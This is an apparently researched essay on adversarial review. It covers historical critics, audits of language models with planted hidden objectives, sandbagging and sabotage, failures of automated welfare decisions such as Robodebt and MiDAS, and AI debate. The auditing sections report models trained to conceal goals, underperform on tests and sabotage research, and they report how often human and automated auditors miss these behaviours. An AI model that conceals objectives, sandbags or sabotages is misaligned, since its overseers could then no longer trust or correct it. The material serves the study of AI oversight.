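Argument works unusually well on this puzzle, however, because almost anyone who hears the explanation of the 7 can see that it is right. Forecasts and business plans rarely have an answer that is so easy to recognize. When people care about an issue and nobody can prove who is right, being strict with the other side's arguments may only harden their own opinions, as in the death penalty experiment that Manin cites. The theory is a better reason to change who checks a plan than to hold a debate about it. The people who wrote the plan are badly placed to find its faults, and colleagues who helped them are not much better placed.

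### Appointed critics in practice

The Catholic Church's office of devil's advocate, which Manin cites, dates from the late sixteenth century. Its holder, officially called the promoter of the faith, questioned the virtues of each candidate for sainthood and looked for natural explanations of the reported miracles. Ozan Varol (2018) notes that a "God's advocate" opposed him. The candidate's side had to answer the objections in writing before the case could go forward.

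In 1983 Pope John Paul II replaced most of this contest with a more inquisitorial procedure, in which an official called a relator supervises a detailed historical study of the candidate. The promoter of the faith now mainly chairs the theologians who assess the study. John Paul II canonised 482 people, while all the earlier popes of the twentieth century together canonised 98.

The critic's absence may not explain the increase in saints, because the same reforms also reduced the number of miracles required and shortened the waiting period, and the pope wanted more saints from more countries. Nobody can check whether the extra saints were accepted wrongly. The Church still heard opponents. Before it beatified Mother Teresa in 2003, it took testimony from the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had written a hostile book about her. Hitchens was an authentic dissenter, but no official now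 had the job of pressing such objections until somebody answered them.

Team B is a well-known case of critics who were wrong. By the mid-1970s, many conservatives thought the regular CIA-led estimates of Soviet nuclear forces understated the threat. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, let outside panels examine the same secret evidence and write a competing assessment. The panel on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, complained that the CIA's analysts counted weapons but neglected intentions, and assumed Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It concluded that Moscow was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

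The panel's complaint about method was reasonable, but some of its claims about weapons were badly wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. When the panel found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

The CIA's analysts had to defend their draft in a meeting with the panel, and by most accounts they did badly. The final estimate that year was grimmer than earlier ones. A Senate committee complained in 1978 that the panel had represented only one segment of opinion. In 1989 a CIA review found that the agency's forecasts had for years overstated how fast Soviet nuclear forces would modernise. If the review was right, the analysts had needed a critic to argue that they were overestimating Soviet forces, rather than underestimating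 them.

Millennium Challenge, an American war game held in the summer of 2002, went wrong in a different way. It cost about $250 million and was meant to test new ideas for fighting a fast, networked war. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the red team, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf. He attacked first and avoided communications that the Americans could intercept. His simulated attack sank 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier.

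The command running the game restored the ships, continued the game, and then restricted what the red team could do. Van Riper stepped down as the red team's commander in protest. In its report, which became public years later, the command conceded that the restrictions had grown until "the end state was scripted".

There were good reasons to restart the game. Thousands of real troops were taking part and would have had little to do if it had ended after a few days. Defenders of the exercise also argued that peacetime rules had placed the simulated fleet closer to the shore than it would be in a war. But after the restart, nobody had to explain how real ships would survive the same attack. Van Riper worried most that commanders would later rely on ideas that had never passed an honest test.

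These cases suggest that a critic needs access to what the insiders know, independence from their conclusions, and someone who is obliged to reply. Van Riper could act freely at first, but the command could undo his result without answering it. Team B had the secret files and a CIA that had to respond, and still made the estimate worse. Its members were independent of the CIA but not of each other, since most of them already held the view they later reported. The duty to reply also fell mostly on the CIA. The panel attacked the CIA's draft line by line, but nobody had the job of attacking the panel's bomber forecast the same way. In the old Church procedure, both sides had to answer, though a case could take decades.

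### Flaws that somebody planted

Researchers can run a better test with a language model than with a war game, because they can give the model a flaw on purpose and then see who finds it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The red team trained a model to pursue whatever a faulty scoring rule would reward, which led it to do odd things such as putting chocolate in every recipe. They also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

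Four teams investigated a model that had a hidden objective, without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

Anthropic later gave the same problem to automated auditors, language models with tools for investigating other models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single auditor solved it 13 per cent of the time and often stuck too long with an early hypothesis. Running many auditors in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic repeated the test without the training data, using a new tool that translates a model's internal numerical states into readable text.

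| Who searched | Access to training data | Found the hidden objective |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams, 2025 | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Human team, 2025 | no | 0 of 1 |
| One automated auditor, 2025 | yes | 13% of attempts |
| Many automated auditors, pooled, 2025 | yes | 42% |
| Automated auditor with older tools, 2026 | no | under 3% |
| Automated auditor with the new tool, 2026 | no | 12–15% |

Access to the training data or to the model's internal states made a large difference to the automated auditors' rates, although the rates are not strictly comparable from year to year because the tools and models changed. Anthropic acknowledges that in practice the useful training data may be very rare or may not exist, so the new tool's modest success is more encouraging than it looks. But the tool's explanations can be false, so an auditor has to check them by other means.

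More access to a model does not always help an auditor. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An automated auditor that could only converse with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts, where an attempt counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right. The best additional tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised the figure to 58.0 per cent.

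Other tools made the auditor worse. One supplied summaries of earlier tests on the same model, and the success rate fell to 30.9 per cent because the auditor relied on the summaries and explored less. One model's hidden behaviour was to become increasingly excited in tone as a conversation went on. The summaries described this accurately, but the auditor mistook it for a habit of pleasing the user. A red team that starts from the insiders' account of the problem may go wrong in the same way.

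The auditor's success also depended on how the researchers had planted and concealed a behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Success at finding one kind of planted flaw is therefore weak evidence that an auditor will find another kind, and even weaker evidence that it will find flaws nobody planted.

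Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that some of these models are easier to audit through an imitator, an ordinary model trained to imitate the flawed model's answers to everyday questions. The imitator picked up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. An automated auditor that read three answers to direct questions identified at least the topic of the behaviour in 78 per cent of trials with the imitators and 38 per cent with the originals.

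The researchers also checked whether the procedure produced false positives. They trained an imitator on a model with no planted behaviour. For 12 of the 14 behaviours tested, this imitator wrongly said it had the behaviour in at most 1.5 per cent of its answers. The advantage largely disappeared when the imitator and the original were built on different underlying models.

### Accusing a sound model

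An auditor who suspects everything will easily find flaws, so *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models designed to look suspicious. Sandbagging means performing worse on a test than one is able to, which could let a model pass a safety test while keeping a dangerous ability. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared two models that sandbagged and three that did not. The sound models could have harmless oddities, such as switching between languages. The investigators, known as the blue team, did not know which models were sandbagging.

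After 160 hours, the blue team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly, the same score it would have gotten by labeling all five as sandbagging.

Yet retraining on a single correct example of how to answer a test question was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. Some of the sound models also improved, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Since the blue team could fix sandbagging but not reliably detect it, an organisation in that position might do better to retrain every model than to ask its critics which ones are sandbagging. But the researchers warn that retraining may work less well on models that sandbag on their own than on models that a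 red team has trained to do it.

A test at Anthropic had better results, under easier conditions. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or damaging code, but did not train them to hide it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with each of these models and with each of two models that were not saboteurs. A researcher who does this kind of review before real releases then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

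The automated auditor alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged individual incriminating conversations correctly, but the other two looked normal in its overall reports and average scores. All five models misbehaved in minor ways, which obscured the serious incidents. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself.

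The auditor wrote that he would "try hard to block broad deployment" of the saboteurs. The exercise did not test whether he would succeed. Anthropic employs him and decides whether to release the model, so it could in principle proceed without answering his objections, as could the command that ran Millennium Challenge.

### What every auditor missed

Reviewers of research face the same difficulties. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) were concerned that AI systems doing safety research might one day sabotage it, so they asked a human expert to play the role of such a system. The expert completed 10 honest research projects, then produced 12 sabotaged versions, each designed to reach a wrong main conclusion. These versions contained 33 planted flaws, from poorly chosen experiments to selective reporting.

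Twenty-five auditors carried out 104 audits. For each audit, they had the full record of a project and 90 minutes, and they could use AI assistants and run their own experiments. Their median estimate of the chance of sabotage was 54 per cent for the sabotaged projects and 40 per cent for the honest ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one sabotaged and one honest project, the auditors' suspicion would be higher for the sabotaged one about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They fully identified a planted flaw in only 17 per cent of their opportunities.

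Honest research also contains bugs, dead ends and doubtful choices, which look much like sabotage to someone looking for it. Auditors who flag a project whenever their suspicion is 54 per cent or higher catch 51 per cent of the sabotaged projects and wrongly flag 31 per cent of the honest ones. About half of the projects in the experiment were sabotaged. If only one in a hundred were, the auditors would flag 51 sabotaged projects and about 3,070 honest ones out of 10,000. An organisation that had to investigate every alarm would soon start ignoring them.

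Using several auditors helped, because they found different flaws. A single audit scored 21.9 per cent on average, with half marks for a partial diagnosis. Combining the best diagnoses from two audits raised the score to 33.9 per cent, and combining all the audits of each project, of which there were three to six, raised it to 47.0 per cent. Two audits would have scored about 39 per cent if auditors' misses were unrelated, so some flaws must have been hard for almost everyone. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no human auditor gave even a partial diagnosis. The combined scores are achievable only if somebody can tell the right diagnoses from the wrong ones.

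Some AI models appeared to do better than the people, even though they could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32 per cent of the flaws, the most of any model, but with only ten projects its lead over the people could be due to chance. Every AI auditor missed one flaw that a human fully identified, and some models found flaws that no human had noticed. The human and AI reports together failed to fully diagnose 13 flaws, five of them serious enough to distort the main conclusion.

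Before the audits, the expert rated how easy each sabotaged project would be to catch. No human or AI auditor identified a single flaw in the projects rated hardest to catch. There were only three of these, and two were very similar, but they suggest that the average of 17 per cent is optimistic. The expert had to sabotage every research question, whereas a real saboteur could wait for the ones where nobody was likely to notice.

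## What happens to errors when automated decisions replace contested ones?

The auditors who missed planted flaws had the job of looking for them, but when software stops someone's benefit, the person who loses the money may be the only one with a reason to look for a mistake. How much this matters depends on how often the software is wrong and how many of its mistakes are corrected.

### The arithmetic of residual error

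Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong at first, and c the share of those errors that somebody later corrects. The residual error is then e(1 − c). Here is an invented example with 10,000 decisions.

| | Wrong at first | Later corrected | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contested system (e = 10%, c = 50%) | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Automated system (e = 6%, c = 5%) | 600 | 30 | 570 |

The program makes 400 fewer mistakes than the contested system, but leaves 70 more people with a wrong decision. It would do better than the contested system if c, the share of its mistakes that are corrected, rose above one in six, because correcting 100 of its 600 mistakes would leave 500, the same number the contested system leaves. If none of its mistakes could be corrected, it would have to be wrong in fewer than 5 per cent of cases to do better.

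The correction rate c is the chance that somebody challenges a wrong decision multiplied by the chance that the challenge succeeds. In the contested system, five in eight of the people wronged might challenge the decision and four in five of those might win, which gives 50 per cent. In the automated system, one in ten might challenge and half of those might win, which gives 5 per cent. If half of all challenges still succeeded, a third of the people wronged would have to challenge for the program to do as well as the contested system. A letter that clearly explains the decision makes people more likely to challenge it, and access to the evidence makes their challenges more likely to succeed.

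The formula leaves out the fact that challenges can also overturn correct decisions. If they overturn a share w of them, the residual error is e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w. If reviewers in the contested system overturn just 71 of its 9,000 correct decisions, it ends up with 571 errors and loses its advantage over the program, provided that challenges to the program's decisions overturn hardly any correct ones.

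The formula also treats each mistake as separate, but a program repeats the same fault in every case that meets the same conditions. One successful challenge could therefore correct thousands of decisions at once, but only if the agency has to apply the result to everyone, which the Australian agency did not have to do.

### Robodebt

The Australian government ran the Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover money it believed it had overpaid to people on benefits. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

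A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the program took a person's yearly earnings from the tax office, averaged them over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each one. Suppose a woman truthfully reports no income for six months while out of work, then finds a job and earns $26,000 by the end of the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, her earnings are $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have concealed that amount every fortnight she was on benefits.

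The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out the royal commission's findings on the scheme. Officials had averaged incomes before, but rarely, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. In 2014 the department that designed the scheme compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed. That year, lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy warned that averaging might be unlawful.

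Recipients had to disprove the debt, often by finding payslips and bank statements from years earlier. Many never tried, and in a 2015 pilot about 60 per cent did not respond when the department tried to contact them. The department later announced that about 80 per cent of its first letters in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20 per cent the error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy, because the 80 per cent included debts that rested only on averaged income and that the recipient had not disproved.

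Several people found the fault early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer on the cases, raised concerns with her superiors in early 2016 and emailed the head of the department in January 2017. Peter Whiteford, a welfare policy professor, also warned about averaging in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

Some recipients got a hearing and won. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, decided that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. The department's lawyers found no error of law, so the department did not appeal. In a later case, officials dropped an appeal after one of their lawyers noted that it would bring the question of legality into public view. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, and the department did not tell other tribunal members about the cases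 it had lost. Each person who appealed therefore had to make the argument from scratch, while the department kept averaging everyone else's income.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, a neutral investigator, did no better when he examined the scheme in early 2017. Officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then falsely claimed they had adjusted the process to take account of it. Both departments later cited his report in the scheme's defence. An inquisitorial check depends on the investigator getting the documents, and here the people under investigation decided which ones he got.

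Lawsuits in the Federal Court, whose rulings are public, ended the scheme. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, and within days the department recalculated her debt. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concludes that the department was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. Deanna Amato sued in June. In September an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, led counsel to advise that there was no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. The report records that the government stopped raising debts solely from averages in November, and that in 2020 it settled a class action and decided to cancel the averaged debts. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion, but the scheme saved an estimated $406 million and cost $971 million.

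The commission called this a systemic failure on which individual review "could make no impression". An agency with thousands of similar cases can concede any case that is about to produce a binding ruling against it, and keep the rule that caused the errors. The appeals corrected some individual debts, but for more than two years after Carney's decision they did not lower the error rate, e, for the next person.

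### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Steve Gray, a law professor who helped unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that the system had replaced human adjudicators. Government Technology reports that MiDAS ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and reopened cases dating back to 2007, for which the original documents were often no longer available.

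The system calculated overpayments and also accused people of fraud. Fraud requires intent, which a mismatch between two records cannot establish. Claimants who later sued alleged that the system sent them a questionnaire and treated a missing reply as confirmation of fraud.

Claimants' lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). But many claimants never reached a lawyer. A state audit in April 2016 found that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). Because of inadequate notices in 2014, people could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000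 Of Fraud*, 2017).

Unusually, there are figures for the accusations that nobody appealed. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93 per cent of the automatic findings examined in a first check were wrong, which led Sander Levin, a member of Congress, to demand a review of all automatic findings. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) gives the results of the full review, which covered 62,784 unappealed findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the figure for findings that involved staff.

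| Fraud findings | Share that did not stand |
|---|---|
| Appealed by the claimant | 92% |
| Sampled in the first state review | 93% |
| Made by the computer alone and never appealed | 85% |
| Made with some staff involvement, reviewed by May 2017 | 47.5% |

The computer alone had made 40,195 of the unappealed findings, so about 34,000 false accusations had stood because nobody contested them. The error rates for appealed and unappealed findings differed by only seven percentage points, even though people with a good case should be more likely to appeal. The lack of an appeal was therefore almost no evidence that a person had committed fraud.

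Findings that involved staff were wrong less often, though still nearly half the time. The comparison is rough, since staff may have handled different kinds of cases, but it suggests that adding a person is a weak safeguard if that person mostly works from the program's output.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, and its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a settlement that made the change formal. In August 2017 the agency announced refunds of more than $20.8 million. By then some of the people accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. A court did not approve a further $20 million, for about 3,000 of the accused, until January 2024. Bridge Michigan credits Gray with exposing the flaws, and a later governor put him in charge of the agency.

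### Software as evidence in a trial

People harmed by faulty software sometimes lose even when they get the full adversarial procedure. The British Post Office prosecuted many of the sub-postmasters who ran its branches after its accounting system, Horizon, reported shortfalls that did not exist. Those prosecuted could have a defence lawyer and a trial. BCS (2025), the British professional body for computing, puts the number of wrongful prosecutions between 1999 and 2015 at more than 900.

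Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. For Horizon, the Post Office's computer system, that evidence was in the fault records of the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied the system. Sub-postmasters and journalists spent years exposing Horizon's errors before a group led by Alan Bates won a civil case in 2019. In 2025, a public inquiry found that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew the original version of Horizon could make errors, according to RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*. The remaining five volumes of the inquiry's report were still some months away when its chairman published *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams,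 2026).

Lawyers and officials disagree about what to change. Probable Futures academics want to shift the burden of proof, so that the prosecution and the developers must show that the software is reliable. The UK government blames deliberate failures to disclose evidence, and points out that changing the presumption of reliability would not stop a party from misleading the court.

Shin's model partly supports the academics, since the Post Office was clearly the better-informed side. If the Post Office had been required to prove Horizon reliable, it could not have won by withholding its fault records. But the model assumes that neither side lies, and an expert willing to testify falsely that the system was sound might still have satisfied the court.

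American defence lawyers face similar obstacles with software that matches faces or interprets mixtures of DNA. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in public defence. The interviewees had trouble finding out how the software worked, finding experts who would help, and persuading judges and jurors to doubt it. Public defenders are also short of time. In one survey that Jin and Salehi cite, almost three quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload.

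Several interviewees complained that when a judge did allow them to examine the software closely, the prosecutors and the company withdrew the evidence. Withdrawing it probably helps that defendant but leaves the software untested for the next one, much as the Australian department's concession to Masterton left averaging in place for everyone else.

### Why overturn rates mislead

Institutions usually know how many appeals succeed but seldom know how many of their decisions are wrong, so the success rate of appeals often serves as a measure of error. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found, for example, that private insurers in the American Medicare Advantage programme wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance in 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. Some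 of these insurers use software to help them decide, but the figures do not separate out the refusals that involved it.

Insurers reversed about 9.6 per cent of all refusals. If the unappealed refusals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, then appeals corrected only 11.7 per cent of the wrong refusals and left well over two million in place. If every patient with a good case appealed, hardly any wrong refusals remained. The published rates are consistent with both possibilities.

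The share of appeals that succeed does not measure how many wrong decisions go uncorrected. Suppose two benefits offices each refuse 1,000 claims. The first wrongly refuses 100 people, and 50 of them appeal, along with ten people whom it rightly refused. Of these 60 appeals, 48 succeed, all from people who were wrongly refused. The second office wrongly refuses 400 people, but only five of them appeal, and four win. Both offices have an overturn rate of 80 per cent, but the first leaves 52 wrong refusals uncorrected and the second leaves 396.

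A careful decision may be reversed because the person sent a missing document with the appeal. The overturn rate can also be low because reviewers defer to the program. The way to find out how often the program is wrong is to recheck a random sample of decisions, including those nobody has appealed, with reviewers who don't know what the program decided. Michigan's review came close to this for fraud findings, but the agency reviewed its own cases and did not cover people the program had wrongly cleared, who had no reason to complain.

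### The judges that software would replace

Human decisions leave much room for improvement. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on how judges decide. Asylum judges differ enormously in how often they grant asylum, even when cases are assigned at random, whereas a program at least treats identical cases identically. Bail judges claim to weigh many factors, but in one experiment a simple rule that used only two of them best described how three quarters of the participants decided.

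Most of the comparisons concern whether to release defendants before trial. If a judge detained a man whom the algorithm would have released, the man had no chance to miss his court date or commit a crime, so nobody can tell whether the algorithm was right. Researchers could assume that he would have behaved like released defendants of the same age and criminal record. But the judge may have detained him because of something missing from the data, such as a gang tattoo, in which case he was more dangerous than they were.

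Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) dealt with much of this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The algorithm can pick ten of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. Because all 90 were released, the researchers know how the other 80 behaved and can compare them with the 80 the strict judge released. They cannot do this for defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, so they tried a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

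In simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Crime here mainly meant failing to appear in court. The judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent, and gave too much weight to the current charge. Strict judges detained more people at every level of risk instead of detaining the riskiest defendants first.

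Later studies are less favourable to full replacement, and much depends on which algorithm replaces which judges. Using the same data, Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions where they make those mistakes improved results, but whether replacing every decision would help depended on how bad one thinks each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) examined the Public Safety Assessment, a simple scoring tool that American courts use, and found that it made more false predictions of new offences than the judges did.

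In practice, the software usually advises judges instead of replacing them. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the first randomised field trial of such advice, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time, but made about as many errors of each kind as judges who did not see them. Angelova and colleagues found that a minority of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they made good use of details it lacked.

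All these studies estimate e, but none measures how many wrong predictions are later corrected. For detention, probably very few are corrected under either system. A detained defendant can show that his file lists someone else's conviction, but he can't show that he would have turned up for trial, because he was in jail. Where nobody can prove a decision wrong afterwards, the right to challenge it adds little, and a lower initial error rate matters more.

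### Proofs that need no opponent

In mathematics, automatic checking can do nearly everything an opponent would do. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and the communities certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks.

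The core of Lean is a small program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. It rejects any step that does not follow, whether or not an advocate points out the gap or argues for accepting the step. A human referee could never have read all 17 million lines. Here automation makes e almost zero, so it hardly matters how small c is.

The exception is the statement at the top of the proof, which people have to check by reading it. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers. To state this in Lean, somebody has to define the zeta function and exclude the right points. If that person makes a subtle mistake, the program will correctly certify a proof of a different theorem. A sceptic who looks for differences between the formal statement and the intended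 one is useful here. Fortunately, the statement and its definitions are tiny compared with the proof.

Robodebt went wrong at the corresponding point. The program divided a person's yearly income by 26 and wrongly treated the result as their income in a particular fortnight, which was the figure the law required. A checker could have proved that the program did every division correctly, but no test of the code against its own specification would have revealed the error. Finding it took people who knew the law or knew what they had earned.

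### Rights to contest, and AI arbitrators

Legislators have tried to protect people's ability to contest automated decisions. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. When a contract or the person's consent allows a firm to make such a decision, the person can demand human intervention, give their side, and contest the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court extended the restriction to credit scores on which a lender relies heavily, even if the lender makes the final decision.

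A right limited to "solely" automated decisions still leaves a large gap. Staff in Michigan had some part in thousands of findings that the agency later reversed. In 2017, an Australian minister required a manual step before the program could calculate an averaged debt, but the unlawful debts continued for more than two years. A right that ends once an official has any part in a decision, even clicking a button, would have missed many of the errors in both places.

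The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended giving affected people a clear path to review, explaining in plain language how the automation works, and publishing the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The first two measures make people more likely to challenge a decision, and the third makes a challenge more likely to succeed. The commission also recommended publishing significant first-level tribunal decisions on social security, so that one person's successful appeal could help others. It also asked the government to consider a body to audit automated decisions, since audits could find errors that nobody had challenged.

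In August 2025, the committee that drafts rules for American federal courts published a proposed rule of evidence, Rule 707, for comment. When a party offers a machine's output without an expert to vouch for it, the output would have to meet the same standard of reliability as expert testimony. The party relying on the software would have to show that the output is reliable, which is roughly what the British academics want.

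AI has also begun to decide some contested cases. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper. Both sides must agree to use it. The software summarises their claims, lets them correct the summary, and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. This automates the judge's work but keeps the advocates, so each side can still expose the other's mistakes. Experiments on AI debate have tested how well a model judges such arguments. Errors that survive the human review will be hard to correct, because American courts seldom set aside an arbitration award for mistakes of fact or law alone.

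## How is a debate between AI systems meant to help a weaker judge?

In AI debate as researchers first proposed it, AI models argue and a person judges, which reverses the roles in the construction arbitrations. The verdict settles a question, as it does in arbitration, but it is also used to train the models.

Because developers train models on scores, somebody has to tell good outputs from bad ones. For a simple task, a person can show the model what to do. For a harder one, such as making a robot do a backflip, the person may be unable to demonstrate it but can still say which of two attempts looks better. Neither method works when a model writes a proof thousands of pages long and the supervisor cannot tell whether it is right. Training then rewards whatever looks right to the supervisor. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise such work.

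### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two models, here called Alice and Bob, and a human judge. It goes as follows, with their example of choosing a holiday:

1. Both models receive a question: "Where should I go on vacation?"
2. Each gives an answer. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks.
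4. The judge reads the debate and decides which model said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, and training adjusts both models to win more often.

After training, a user can ask for an answer without holding a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues thought only experiments could show whether this was true in a given setting. If lying is harder, models that keep trying to win should end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

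Alice and Bob have more freedom than lawyers, since nobody assigns them a side and both may give the same answer. But the rules are stricter in that a model can win by refuting a single point its opponent relies on, and it loses if it changes its argument. If Alice had answered the case for Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Bob should have won.

This strictness keeps debates short. All the possible arguments about a holiday form an enormous tree, with replies branching off every point, and a debate follows one path through it. If both models choose their best moves, the result of the debate is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can watch one game of Go between two professionals and learn something about which of them is better without understanding most of the moves.

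### Splitting a long calculation

A debate can also reduce a calculation to one step for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues used the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must divide the range in half and give a count for each half. Her total is wrong, so if the two counts add up to it, at least one of them is wrong too. Bob points to a wrong count, and Alice must then divide that half in the same way.

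| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 9 |

Alice is now committed to saying that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, and Bob wins. If Alice had given the right total, she could have given the right count at every step, and Bob would have had no error to catch. The judge only adds pairs of numbers and checks whether one number is prime at the end. For a range of about a million numbers, splitting the range in half twenty times is enough.

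The same method works for a long simulation. Alice states the result after all the steps and after half of them, Bob disputes one half, and they repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single step.

### What the judge could decide in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to describe how much debate could help a weaker judge. They replaced the human judge with H, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square or cube. H reads a question q and the debaters' statements, then answers 1 for yes or 0 for no. H can decide harder problems when the debaters make more statements.

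| Statements before the verdict | Answer is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P |
| One, by Alice | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| One by Alice, one by Bob | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …: H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", so the question in the third row is whether Alice can say something that leads to a yes whatever Bob replies.

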